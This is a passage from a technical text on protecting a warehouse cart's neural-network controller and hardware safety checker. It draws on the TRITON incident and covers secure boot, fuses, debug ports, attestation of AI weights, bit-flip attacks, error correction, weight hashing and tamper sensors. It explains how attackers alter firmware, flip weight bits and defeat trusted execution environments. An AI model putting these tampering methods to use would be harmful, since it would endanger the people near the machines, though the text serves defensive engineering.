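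The attackers started in the plant's office network, moved to the network that runs the machinery and from there reached the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Each controller has a key switch and accepts new programs only when the key is in the PROGRAM position. The key was in that position, according to reports by two security companies, Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* and Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware Is Bold and Important*. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's ICS-CERT, adds that the protocol for loading programs required no authentication. With the key at PROGRAM, the attackers therefore needed little more than a connection to load a program.

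The permanent copy of the controllers' firmware, their built-in software, was in memory that nobody can rewrite. But the controllers ran a second copy in working memory, and the malware altered that copy. It added a hidden function that let the attackers read and change the controller's memory whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back afterwards would not have locked them out. A restart would probably have removed the alteration, but a plant rarely restarts its safety controllers during production.

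Bugs in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly and shut the plant down, and engineers investigating the shutdown found the malware. Without those bugs, the plant could have kept running with no working protection. ICS-CERT explains that a safety system does not control the process, so disabling it does not cause an accident by itself. An accident happens when the process later fails or somebody makes it fail. Similarly, a cart with a disabled checker drives normally until its network makes a dangerous mistake.

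Later Triconex models can require signed programs. ICS-CERT calls this a stop-gap at best, because attackers who control the programming workstation can use the signing credentials it holds. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that plants were still using older versions.

ICS-CERT advises plants to turn the key to PROGRAM only when necessary, and the FBI recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in that position. The cart can have a stronger safeguard, because stopping it causes little disruption. If its service switch cuts power to the motors in the programming position, a cart whose key is left there by mistake will not move, and somebody will soon turn the key back.

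### Read-only boot code and fuses

When a chip powers up, it first runs its boot code. The factory can build this code into the chip's wiring, as it does with hardwired weights, so that no file or port can change it. But the boot code's main job is to load a larger program from flash memory, which remains writable. A bug in hardwired boot code also can't be fixed in chips that have already been made.

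Fuses store information that differs from chip to chip or isn't known when the factory makes the masks, such as a serial number or the key that the chip should trust. A fuse is a tiny element that a strong current changes permanently, usually from 0 to 1.

Someone with access to the programming circuit can still burn the fuses that are at 0. Suppose the cart's braking figure of 4 metres per second squared is stored as 0100. Burning two more fuses would change it to 0111, or 7, and the checker would brake far too late. Designers can detect this by also storing the opposite pattern, 1011. If any extra fuse is burnt, the two patterns are no longer opposites, and the chip can then block startup. Designers can also add a lock fuse that disables further programming.

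*Remote Security Threats and Protection of Modern FPGA-SoC Architectures* (Gross, 2023) studied chips that combine processors with an FPGA. In one attack, a malicious circuit on the FPGA wrote the fingerprint of a public key into the chip's fuses. Those fuses determine whose software the chip accepts, so an attacker who writes to them before the owner does could make the chip accept their software. The factory should therefore burn or lock every security fuse before delivery, including those for features that the manufacturer doesn't use.

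### Secure boot

Secure boot extends the protection from the boot code to everything it loads. It relies on a pair of keys. The manufacturer signs software with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to sign. On a typical chip, the start-up works as follows:

1. The processor runs the boot code from read-only memory.
2. The boot code reads the manufacturer's public key from flash and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the key changes. It compares this with the fingerprint in the fuses. Storing only the fingerprint takes a few hundred fuses instead of several thousand.
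3. The boot code uses the public key to check the signature on the next program, the loader. If the check fails, the chip stops.
4. The loader checks the main program in the same way before starting it, and if there are further programs, each one checks the next.

Checking signatures blocks attacks that alter programs in flash memory, because an altered program no longer matches its signature. The signatures also have to cover the data. If the cart's thresholds are in a separate unsigned file, an attacker can change the one for braking without altering any code.

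Secure boot does not protect the working copy after start-up, so it would have done little against Triton, which altered the running copy and left the permanent firmware intact. Secure boot also depends on protecting the signing key. The manufacturer should keep that key off the network, in a device that signs files but never reveals the key. Attackers who take over the computer that sends files to this device can still get their own file signed, so a person should approve each signature.

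Attackers can also exploit old software, because its signatures usually remain valid. Suppose version 3 of the checker's program leaves out the allowance for sensor errors and version 4 corrects this. An attacker can reload version 3, and it passes every signature check. To prevent this, the chip records the oldest version it may run in a counter, often a row of fuses. After the update to version 4, the chip burns one more fuse, and the loader then rejects version 3. With 32 fuses, the manufacturer can retire old versions 32 times.

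The counter prevents the chip from running old versions, but it doesn't protect against undiscovered flaws in the current one. The old version can still run until the chip burns the fuse. If the chip burns it immediately and version 4 turns out to be faulty, nobody can go back to version 3. The chip should therefore start the new version and pass a braking test before burning the fuse.

### Debug ports

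Engineers use a debug port to stop the processor and to read and change its memory. The factory needs the port to load the first program and test the chip. If the port stays open after that, someone with a cheap adapter can wait until secure boot has checked every signature and then change the braking figure in working memory.

The safest option is a fuse that permanently disconnects the debug port, but the manufacturer then cannot use the port to examine a cart that comes back after a crash. Many chips offer a compromise in which the port opens only for someone who proves that they have a secret key. Each cart should have its own key, so that a stolen key opens the port on only one cart. As with the service switch, an open debug port should keep the motors off.

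Closing the debug port does not close other service connections. Many chips have a recovery mode that accepts a new program through an ordinary serial port when normal start-up fails, and this mode must also check the program's signature.

### Authenticated FPGA configuration

An FPGA checks its configuration file because it has no program to check. The chip holds a key and rejects any file without a valid signature or authentication code, which prevents an attacker from loading a malicious file through the external flash chip. Such a file can do more damage than a wrong rule. Huffmire and colleagues note that it can destroy an FPGA by causing a short circuit. They also point out that the manufacturer has to build a key into the finished product, and that attackers may try to steal it.

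An FPGA can accept a new configuration while it is running, so a check at start-up is not enough. On the chips Gross studied, software could load unsigned configurations even after a secure boot. The manufacturer trusted the reconfiguration interface because it assumed that secure boot had already checked the software that used it. But signed software can have bugs, and malware that exploits one gets access to the same interface.

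Gross showed that, on one chip, the Zynq UltraScale+, malicious circuits on the FPGA could bypass the memory protection that separates programs. They compromised both secure boot and software running under ARM's TrustZone. The proposed remedy uses TrustZone to restrict access to the reconfiguration interface, so that ordinary software cannot load a circuit directly. This makes it harder to insert a malicious circuit, but the restriction must be in place before the attacker loads one.

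The cart avoids most of this problem if its FPGAs have no built-in processor and load new files only through the service port. The designers should also leave out the internal port that lets a circuit on the FPGA rewrite parts of the chip. They would still need to protect the service port and the key that authorises new files.

Designers who have to put the checker and the network on one FPGA can inspect each new configuration file before they sign it. Huffmire and colleagues surround each circuit with a "moat", a strip of the chip where the design software may not place wires, and allow connections only at declared crossings called drawbridges. An analysis tool then checks that the finished configuration has no other connections and that nothing bypasses the monitor. This catches mistakes and hidden wires in files that go through the manufacturer, but it doesn't help if the chip also accepts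 files from elsewhere.

### Attestation

The protections described so far try to prevent changes, while attestation lets someone detect them remotely. Before a shift, the warehouse's server could send each cart a new random number. A protected part of the cart's chip would hash the loaded configuration and settings, sign the hash together with the random number, and send back the result. The server would compare the hash with a list of approved ones and give no work to a cart that fails the check. Because the random number is different each time, malware can't replay an earlier correct answer.

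Attestation can reveal changes made before the chip computed the hash, but it does not block any write path. It helps only if someone checks the result and acts on it. If the chip computes the hash only at start-up, later changes go unnoticed. In the Triton case, a hash of the permanent firmware would have looked normal. ICS-CERT published a pattern for finding the malware's files on workstations, but nobody could run it on the controllers themselves.

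The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard released in September 2026, applies attestation to the weights of large AI models. It comes from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI software in isolated hardware so that operators cannot inspect it (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Companies that build models sometimes have to run them on a customer's computers, where only a contract protects against misuse. The standard keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets conditions the builder has approved.

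Before software can use the weights, it must request a single-use random challenge from a key server, the broker. The processor (and the GPU, if required) then produces signed evidence that ties together the challenge, a hash of the running software and a temporary key. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates have not been revoked and the evidence is fresh. If every check passes, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this software can open.

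The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any of this on real chips. Its test suite has 91 checks of the protocol's logic but skips the cryptographic verification of the GPU. OPAQUE says that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Even on real hardware, the broker cannot distinguish an approved chip's signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted that chip's key. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

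### Whether anyone should be able to change the checker

These protections control who can make a change, but designers also have to decide which changes should be possible at all. Making a checker unchangeable prevents updates from corrupting it, but also from fixing it. If its rule or boot code is wrong, every cart has the same fault until someone replaces its chip.

To test the options, suppose that after a year of use the cart's brakes can decelerate the cart at only 3 metres per second squared. The wall rule assumes 4, so the checker brakes too late.

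One policy is to allow no changes. The designers could use an FPGA whose connections become permanent when an engineer first programs it, which avoids the cost of custom masks. They would have to assume worn brakes from the start. With a braking figure of 3, the cart stops 18 centimetres further from the wall even when its brakes are new. When braking falls below 3, the warehouse has to replace the brakes, since nobody can change the number. Requiring replacement is sensible for a safety device, but the circuit should also measure how quickly the cart slows and keep it parked if the brakes are too weak.

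A more flexible policy fixes the rule and lets authorised people adjust a few numbers within limits, as TAIGA's guard does with its authenticated values. For the cart, the designers can build four versions of the constants into the circuit and let a two-bit setting choose between them:

| Assumed braking strength | Distance needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.582 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | 0.659 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.762 m |
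| 2.5 m/s² | 0.906 m |

Two extra bits bring the number of combinations of inputs and settings to about 537 million. At a million tests per second, engineers can still test all of them on the finished chip in nine minutes.

Limiting the allowed settings reduces the harm from a stolen key but does not remove it. If the checker accepted any number, an attacker could enter a braking strength of 400, and the cart would hit the wall at about 2 metres per second. If it accepts only the four settings, the worst choice for a cart whose brakes have worn to 3 is the original 4, and the cart would hit the wall at about half that speed.

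The designers can improve on this by treating increases and decreases in the setting differently. A lower setting only makes the cart more cautious, so the warehouse can send one by radio with an authentication code. An attacker who misuses this can slow the carts, which is a nuisance but not a danger. A higher setting should require both a technician to turn the service switch at the cart and the manufacturer's signature after a brake test. The switch stops remote attackers, and the signature stops a warehouse manager who has the switch key and wants faster carts. The signed message should include the cart's serial number and a fresh random number from the cart, so that nobody can use it on another cart or reuse it when the brakes have worn again.

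Checking a signature takes far more circuitry than the wall rule, so the signature checker should be a separate circuit, connected to the rule only by the two wires that carry the setting. A bug in the checker could then select the wrong setting but could not switch off the rule.

The third policy allows any change but makes changes difficult. Two of three engineers must sign a new configuration with keys on separate devices, and a technician must load it at each cart. At ten minutes per cart, two hundred carts take about 33 hours. Only this policy lets the manufacturer correct a wrong formula without replacing chips. If the circuit lost the top bit of a calculation, as in the overflow example, a new configuration file would fix the error.

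Requiring several signatures helps only if the engineers check the configuration independently. If they all sign a file from one computer, an attacker needs to infect only that computer. Each engineer should build the configuration from source on a separate machine and confirm that the results match. The write path also lasts as long as the cart, perhaps long after the original engineers have left and their keys have passed to someone else.

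Full updates make sense for the first few trial carts, while engineers are still finding mistakes in the rule. The fixed rule with four settings is better for the full fleet, because the rule is short enough to test completely and the only number likely to need changing is safe to change in one direction. If an error still turns up, replacing two hundred small chips is expensive but possible. Signed remote updates with a version counter are enough for the control network, because the checker does not rely on it. This holds only if the radio processor can do nothing but deliver the file and the network's FPGA checks the signature itself.

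### What European law requires

A manufacturer that sells the cart in Europe has to follow two laws, one meant mainly to prevent unsafe changes and the other to make security fixes possible.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. They must also protect hardware that gives access to such software, which on the cart would include the service port. The machine has to record evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not, and be able to show which safety software is installed. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

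The regulation also allows a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The screen used to supervise the carts should therefore have no control for changing the braking figure.

These rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August summary by the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP. In CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups had asked in January for the cybersecurity provisions to be postponed, but EUROGIP still gave the original date. EUROGIP also reports that a July 2026 amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements.

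The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software products with digital elements. Where these requirements apply, manufacturers must ensure that security updates can fix vulnerabilities and must protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or longer if the product is likely to stay in use, unless its expected use is shorter than five years. Where technically feasible, they must provide security fixes separately from new functions, so a warehouse could fix the cart's radio without accepting a retrained network. The act does not require automatic updates for industrial products where an update could interfere with operations.

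Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026).

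A checker that nobody can update is hard to reconcile with a duty to provide updates. The act lets a manufacturer justify in its risk assessment why a requirement does not apply, for example because it is incompatible with the nature of the product. The manufacturer of the cart could argue that a write path to the wall rule would create more risk than it removes. Regulators may not accept this argument, since the act's own example concerns interoperability standards, not circuits that designers deliberately made unchangeable. The manufacturer would still have to address any vulnerability in the checker, if necessary by replacing the chip.

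The Machinery Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to be able at all times to correct machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to keep them safe. This may not cover a network that stops learning before delivery. Signed updates to the network would help meet the requirement either way, and the checker's circuit can stay fixed because it never learns.

The regulation requires a log of interventions and of every version of the safety software uploaded after the sale, whichever of the three policies the cart uses. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. A fixed wall rule has no new versions, but a change to its braking setting is an intervention that the cart should record. The main processor should not be able to erase that record.

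## Protecting weights and circuits from faults and physical attack

Secure boot checks the cart's weights only once, when the chip starts. It can't catch a bit that changes later because of a stray particle, an ageing memory cell, a dip in the supply voltage or tampering. The chip therefore also needs checks that repeat while the cart is driving. Someone who can open the housing may get around those checks too, so the circuits may need an enclosure that reacts to being opened.

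### What one wrong bit can do

Chips normally store an 8-bit weight so that the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight +64 is stored as 01000000. Flipping the lowest bit changes it to 65, which hardly matters, but flipping the top bit changes it to −64, so a laser reading that used to switch a hidden unit on now switches it off. The examples for the cart use 8-bit weights for simplicity. The 3-bit weights that suit its small FPGA take less memory, but a flipped top bit can change their sign too.

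A wrong weight also lasts longer than a wrong sensor reading. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), which tested simulated drones, explains that an error in a camera image affects a single frame. The weights don't change during flight, so an error in one affects every later calculation that uses it.

The change may go unnoticed. *PHOENIX* (2026) lists three possible results of a hardware error: the output stays correct, the output is wrong without any warning, or the program crashes. Users notice only the crash. On the cart, the altered weight might belong to a hidden unit that is active only near a wall. In an open aisle, the unit outputs zero with either the original or the altered weight, so the cart drives normally until it approaches a wall.

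Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, counted how often errors go unnoticed in a network with 128 hidden units that imitates one step of an encryption method. They changed one weight or bias at a time to every possible wrong value and tested each change on every input. Only 6,978 of about 264 million combinations produced a wrong answer. The network picks the largest of 256 outputs, so an error matters only if it changes which output is largest. An error can slightly shift the cart's outputs, which are amounts of drive and steering, but such a shift is also easy to miss.

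Large models can also fail without obvious signs. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, simulated 160 badly placed bit errors in a language model with eight billion weights. Its text stayed fluent, but its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 70 to 37 per cent.

Engineers can look in advance for bits that would be dangerous if flipped. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool that checks whether bit flips can change a network's result anywhere in a given region of inputs. Such a tool could help show which of the 40,976 stored bits in the cart's network need the most protection.

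### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with the data and uses them to find and repair a wrong bit. For a single 8-bit weight, the method works as follows:

1. The memory numbers 12 positions. It puts check bits in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the weight in the other eight, with the top bit in position 3.
2. Each check bit covers the positions whose numbers include it when written as a sum of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Position 3 is 1 + 2, so checks 1 and 2 cover it. The memory sets each check bit so that the number of ones it covers is even.
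3. When the chip reads the weight, it repeats the checks. If the top bit has flipped, checks 1 and 2 fail while 4 and 8 pass. The failed checks add up to 3, the position of the wrong bit, and the chip flips it back.

The usual version of the error-correcting code, which *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) applies to network weights, adds an extra check bit that covers all the other bits. This lets the chip detect two wrong bits, but not repair them. Three or more wrong bits can look like a single error, and the chip then changes a bit that was correct.

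Memories usually protect 64 bits of data with 8 check bits, because using five check bits for every eight bits of data would be wasteful. The overhead is 12.5 per cent, according to *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026). At that rate, the cart would need 641 extra bytes. The chip should also write each corrected value back to memory, so that the first error isn't still there if a second occurs.

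For large networks, 12.5 per cent is a lot of memory, and much of it protects bits that hardly matter. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity* therefore gives the most important bits of each number full protection, the next group less, and the lowest bits none. Rahaman and colleagues store the check bits inside the weights. For every 16 weights, their circuit calculates 14 check bits from the top seven bits of each weight and writes them over the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. This method needs no extra memory and detects every single-bit error. In a chip design that they synthesised but did not manufacture, the checker added 0.41 per cent to the accelerator's area and 0.63 per cent to its power use, without slowing it down.

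That circuit only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software. A version that made repairs itself would need a 140-kilobyte buffer and would silently miscorrect 44 to 47 per cent of the blocks with more errors than it could handle. Engineers have to write the check bits into the weights before the final tests, because doing so changes the network slightly. The cart has little reason to use the method, because ordinary check bits would take only 641 bytes.

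Random errors are usually scattered, but an attacker may concentrate them until one group of weights has more than the error-correcting code can repair. Rahaman and colleagues simulated an attack that put 500 errors in an image classifier. When neighbouring weights were grouped together, 22 groups had too many errors to repair, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing. When a secret key determined the groups, none had more than three errors, and accuracy stayed at 95 per cent. Their tests with random errors are less convincing because they placed errors only in the protected layers.

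The Hacker News (2025) reported that deliberately induced memory errors had made an AI model on an NVIDIA graphics processor less accurate, and NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error correction. By August 2026, NVIDIA was advising that error correction is not a complete defence by itself, according to OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers. It said operators should also restrict which parts of the host computer's memory the graphics processor can reach, and monitor the number of corrected errors. The cart should log that number too, since a sudden rise can indicate a failing chip or an attack.

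### Checking the calculation

A chip can read every weight correctly and still multiply wrongly. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) attributes such errors to radiation, ageing parts and manufacturing defects, and notes that error-correcting memory doesn't catch them. On a rewritable FPGA, a flipped configuration bit can change the circuit itself. Bits can still flip in the registers that hold intermediate results, even if the weights are built into the chip's wiring and can't change.

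The most direct protection is to calculate everything twice and compare the results. One run of the network takes a few microseconds on the cart's FPGA, so a second run adds little delay. However, a permanently damaged multiplier would give the same wrong answer both times. Comparing two separate circuits, each with its own copy of the weights, would reveal the damage. With 3-bit weights, both should fit on the small Artix-7, since a similar network with 2-bit weights used only about a quarter of it.

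With two copies, the chip can detect that one is wrong but not which. A third copy lets it take a majority vote and keep running, which matters for a machine that can't safely stop. But *FRL-FI* (2022) estimates that, compared with a simple range check, the extra hardware for three copies would shorten a drone's safe flight distance by 9.3 per cent on one model and by 87.8 per cent on another, the DJI Spark.

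Duplicating the cart's checker is more important than duplicating the network, and it takes less circuitry because the checker is small. The designers can build two copies and have the brakes release only while both output an approval signal. A fault in one copy then causes an unnecessary stop at worst. If one copy works with inverted bits, a disturbance that affects both is less likely to cause the same error in each.

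Range limits add less overhead than a second copy of the network. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes the method. Engineers run the network on normal inputs, record the highest and lowest values in each layer, and add limits to selected layers. If a value later falls outside its limits, the network can replace it with the nearest permitted value or set it to zero. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares the two responses.

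On the cart, range limits would catch about half of the worst errors. Suppose a laser reading of 200 reaches a hidden unit through a weight of −64. If the top bit flips, the weight becomes +64 and the unit's sum rises by 25,600, probably far above any sum in the test drives. The opposite flip, from +64 to −64, lowers the sum by 25,600. The unit then outputs zero, which is a normal value, so the range limit doesn't catch the error.

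*FRL-FI* puts the limits on the weights themselves, with a margin of 10 per cent, and adds less than 2.7 per cent to the running time. This works for number formats in which one flipped bit can turn a small weight into an enormous one. It would do little for the cart, because the cart's integer weights already use nearly the whole range, so a change from +64 to −64 would stay within the limits.

Between commands, the chip can also run test inputs with known answers. An integer network always gives the same output for the same input, so any difference indicates a fault in the weights or the circuit. A test can reveal a wrong weight only if it switches on the hidden units that the weight affects. Engineers can select the tests by flipping each of the 40,976 bits in turn in simulation and checking that at least one test gives a different answer. With 20 tests, that takes about 820,000 runs,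 or roughly seven minutes at half a millisecond each. If none of the 20 tests detects a flip, engineers need to add another test, unless the flip has no effect on any input.

Test inputs offer little protection against an attacker who knows them. Alam and colleagues counted many changes that do not affect the outputs, so an attacker would have plenty of ways to alter the cart's behaviour near a wall while keeping all 20 answers correct.

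### Hashing the weights while the machine runs

A hash covers every bit of the weights, including those that no test input exercises. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same SHA-256 hash. It processes data in 64-byte blocks, so the cart's 5,122 bytes make 81 blocks with the required padding. A hash circuit that takes 65 clock cycles per block needs 5,265 cycles, or about 53 microseconds at 100 megahertz. That fits easily into the cart's control period of 10 milliseconds, and would also fit easily into a period of 1 millisecond.

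The cart can therefore hash its weights before every command. If the hash is wrong, the hash circuit withholds the command. The checker applies the brakes after three missing commands, as it does for any other network failure. A change just after one check can affect only one command before the next check.

In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) tested a way to detect and recover from tampering on a small self-driving car. The car's computer hashed the weights and settings of the network that detects pedestrians and stop signs, and compared the result with a reference in a protected location. If they differed, the car switched to a trusted backup network and restored the original files while it kept driving. In one test, it stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the researchers tampered with its software.

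The car detected every change at speeds of up to 1.75 metres per second, whether it checked every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. In Tsai and colleagues' example, detection took 0.030 seconds and restoring the files took another 0.002. But with checks every 5 seconds, a change made just after a check can go unnoticed for almost 5 seconds, in which the car could travel nearly 9 metres. The hash check also appears to have run on the same computer as the software under attack, so malware with full control of that computer could have switched it off, a weakness that the cart avoids by using a separate hash circuit.

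Frequent hashing is possible because the cart's network is so small. The table shows how long the same circuit would need for larger models.

| Model | Size | SHA-256 blocks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart's network | 5,122 bytes | 81 | 53 microseconds |
| Image classifier, 138 million one-byte weights | 138 megabytes | 2.2 million | 1.4 seconds |
| Language model, 8 billion one-byte weights | 8 gigabytes | 125 million | 81 seconds |
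| Very large model | 100 gigabytes | 1.6 billion | 17 minutes |

An ordinary processor takes several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). Operators of large models therefore tend to check the weights once. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a language model on computers around the world, each machine hashed the weights after downloading them and discarded any copy whose hash didn't match. Spoczynski and Melara warn that an attacker can change the weights between such a check and their use, for example while they move from the main processor to the graphics processor.

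*Sentry* (2025) hashes the weights on the graphics processor itself, which can process many pieces at once. It hashes each layer's blocks, combines the results into one hash per layer, and combines those into a hash for the whole model. If only one layer changes, the other layers' hashes remain valid.

A hash detects accidental changes reliably, but it detects deliberate ones only if the reference value is also protected, because someone who can replace both the weights and the reference will pass the check. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool that checks model files before a program loads them, can therefore add an authentication code, which takes a secret key to produce. The same key checks the code, so a thief who extracts the key from one cart can produce valid codes for any cart that shares it. A digital signature is safer because the carts need only the public key. The manufacturer can put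 the reference hash in the signed configuration file, and the FPGA can keep the hash in a register that no other part of the cart can write to.

A simple sum of the weights is faster than a hash but much easier to defeat, because raising one weight by 1 and lowering another by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. *RADAR* (2021) makes such sums safer by using a secret key to determine which weights to add and which to subtract, and by grouping weights from distant parts of the memory. This may be worthwhile for a network too large to hash constantly, but the cart can use the proper hash.

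### Encrypted and authenticated memory

The cart's weights fit on the chip, but larger networks keep theirs in separate memory chips, where someone with access to the board could read or change them. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, describe how accelerators usually protect such memory:

1. When the accelerator writes a block of data, it raises the block's version number by one.
2. It encrypts the block's address and version number with a secret key. The result is a string of random-looking bits. Wherever that string has a 1, the accelerator flips the corresponding bit of the data.
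3. It calculates a short tag from the block, its address and its version number, again with a secret key, and stores the tag in the memory.
4. When it reads the block back, it recalculates the tag. If the tags differ, it rejects the block. If they match, it flips the same bits again to recover the data.

The tag protects the weights from alteration. With this kind of encryption alone, flipping a stored bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, so an attacker could turn +64 into −64 without being able to read either number. The address stops an attacker from swapping two blocks, and the version number stops them from restoring an old one. The version numbers also need protection, usually through a tree of hashes whose top value stays on the chip.

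An 8-byte tag for each 64-byte block increases memory traffic by 12.5 per cent, the same proportion as ordinary error correction. Xuan and colleagues combine all the tags in a layer into one, which is small enough to keep on the chip. Swapping two blocks would leave a plain combination unchanged, so they include each block's position in its tag. In simulations of a server chip and a smaller chip for portable devices, their design reduced the performance overhead by just over 12 per cent. They assume that nobody can observe or disturb the accelerator itself, so the design doesn't replace the checks on the calculation.

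Weights are easier to protect than most data because they don't change while the network runs. The chip can keep a single version number for all of them, which changes only when someone installs an update.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a processor. The processor keeps other software, including the operating system, out of it and encrypts any data that leaves the chip. Cloud customers use these environments to run programs on computers whose operators they don't fully trust.

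Accelerators make this harder. *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) points out that an accelerator outside the protected area receives only encrypted data, which it can't use for ordinary calculations. Designers can include the accelerator in the trusted part of the system, but then its hardware and supply chain must be trustworthy too. Spoczynski and Melara plan to use an Intel extension that connects the processor's protected area to a graphics processor through a secure channel. In 2025 they still listed tamper-proof verification as a capability that would have to wait for that hardware.

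People with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial trusted execution environments from both Intel and AMD, as both companies acknowledge in their notices. AMD announces no countermeasures in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it never meant its product to withstand physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In a separate notice, Intel explains that its standard memory encryption does not protect against altered or replayed data when the attacker has physical access. Some newer Intel processors have an optional integrity mode that adds protection against some of these attacks.

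Intel advises customers to find out how well the computers they rely on are physically protected. In a guarded data centre, a trusted execution environment can be a good defence against malware and other customers. But a warehouse owner can work on a cart in private for a week, so the cart's checker should not depend on a trusted execution environment, although one could help to protect the radio processor's software.

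### Keys from a chip's physical variation

Encrypted memory and attestation both need a secret key on the chip. Fuses can store the key, but they keep it even when the power is off, so an attacker with a good microscope has time to look for it.

A physical unclonable function avoids this by deriving the key from small manufacturing differences. A common version uses ordinary working memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it. Differences between the cell's transistors usually determine which value it takes, so the pattern of 0s and 1s varies from chip to chip but is nearly the same each time a given chip starts. The chip turns the pattern into a key, uses the key and then erases it.

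The pattern varies slightly between starts, so the chip has to correct errors. At the factory, the chip picks a random key, assigns several cells to each key bit, and records whether each cell normally matches its bit or has the opposite value. At each start, the chip flips the values of the cells recorded as opposite, then takes the majority value for each bit. If the cells aren't biased overall toward 0 or 1, the record alone doesn't reveal the key.

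Suppose each cell comes up wrong 10 per cent of the time. With five cells per bit, the vote goes wrong for about 0.9 per cent of the bits. A 256-bit key needs every bit to be right, so the chip would get a wrong key in 89 per cent of starts. With 25 cells per bit, the key would be wrong in about one start in 24,000, but the cells would use 800 bytes of memory. Real designs use more efficient codes. They also have to allow for heat, cold and ageing, which can change how the cells settle.

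This makes a key harder to steal from a chip that is switched off, but it doesn't protect the key while the chip is using it. Malware that can make the chip sign messages doesn't need to know the key. It also doesn't stop anyone from altering the checker. On the cart, such a key is useful for attestation, but the wall rule doesn't need one.

### Tamper sensors and sealed modules

Designers can add sensors that detect when someone who has the device tries to open it or interfere with it. Ordinary use can also set off most of these sensors.

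| Sensor | What triggers it | Possible false alarm on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh of fine wires over the chip or around the module | A break or a short circuit in the wires | Vibration cracks a wire |
| Voltage sensor | A supply voltage outside set limits | The motors start on a weak battery |
| Clock sensor | A clock that runs too fast or too slowly, compared with a second one on the chip | Cold weather slows one of the clocks |
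| Light sensor | Light inside a closed housing | The case cracks in a collision |
| Temperature sensor | Heat or cold outside the operating range | The cart enters a cold store |

A mesh works better if its signal keeps changing, because an attacker then can't replace the broken part with a plain piece of wire. The mesh also has to work when the cart is switched off, so the module needs its own small battery. The battery runs down after some years, and the module can't distinguish this from an attack, so the warehouse has to replace the battery before then.

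The designers also have to decide what to enclose. A mesh over the checker chip achieves little if the chip's output runs along an open cable to the motor driver, because anyone with pliers can bypass the checker there. The checker, motor driver and brake circuit should therefore share one sealed housing, filled with hard resin so that nobody can reach the connections without breaking something. The motor driver gets hot, so the housing needs a metal side to carry the heat away. Nobody can repair the sealed module, so if one part fails, the warehouse has to replace all of it.

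The laser scanner has to stay outside. A secret key in the scanner lets the checker detect a false signal on the cable, but not a piece of tape over the lens. The checker can catch some of this kind of tampering by comparing the scanner with the wheel sensor. If the wheel sensor shows the cart moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second but the scanner shows the distance isn't shrinking, at least one of the readings is wrong.

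A determined owner can also remove the whole module and install an ordinary motor driver, and no sensor in the old module can prevent that. But a cart without the original module can't produce a valid attestation, so an inspector or insurer who asks for one will discover the replacement.

### Erasing keys on a moving machine

When a sensor detects tampering, a payment terminal or bank security module typically erases its keys and stops working. This is safe for a stationary device, but a cart travelling at 2 metres per second would keep moving, with nothing steering it if the control network needed a key to read an encrypted message or reload its weights.

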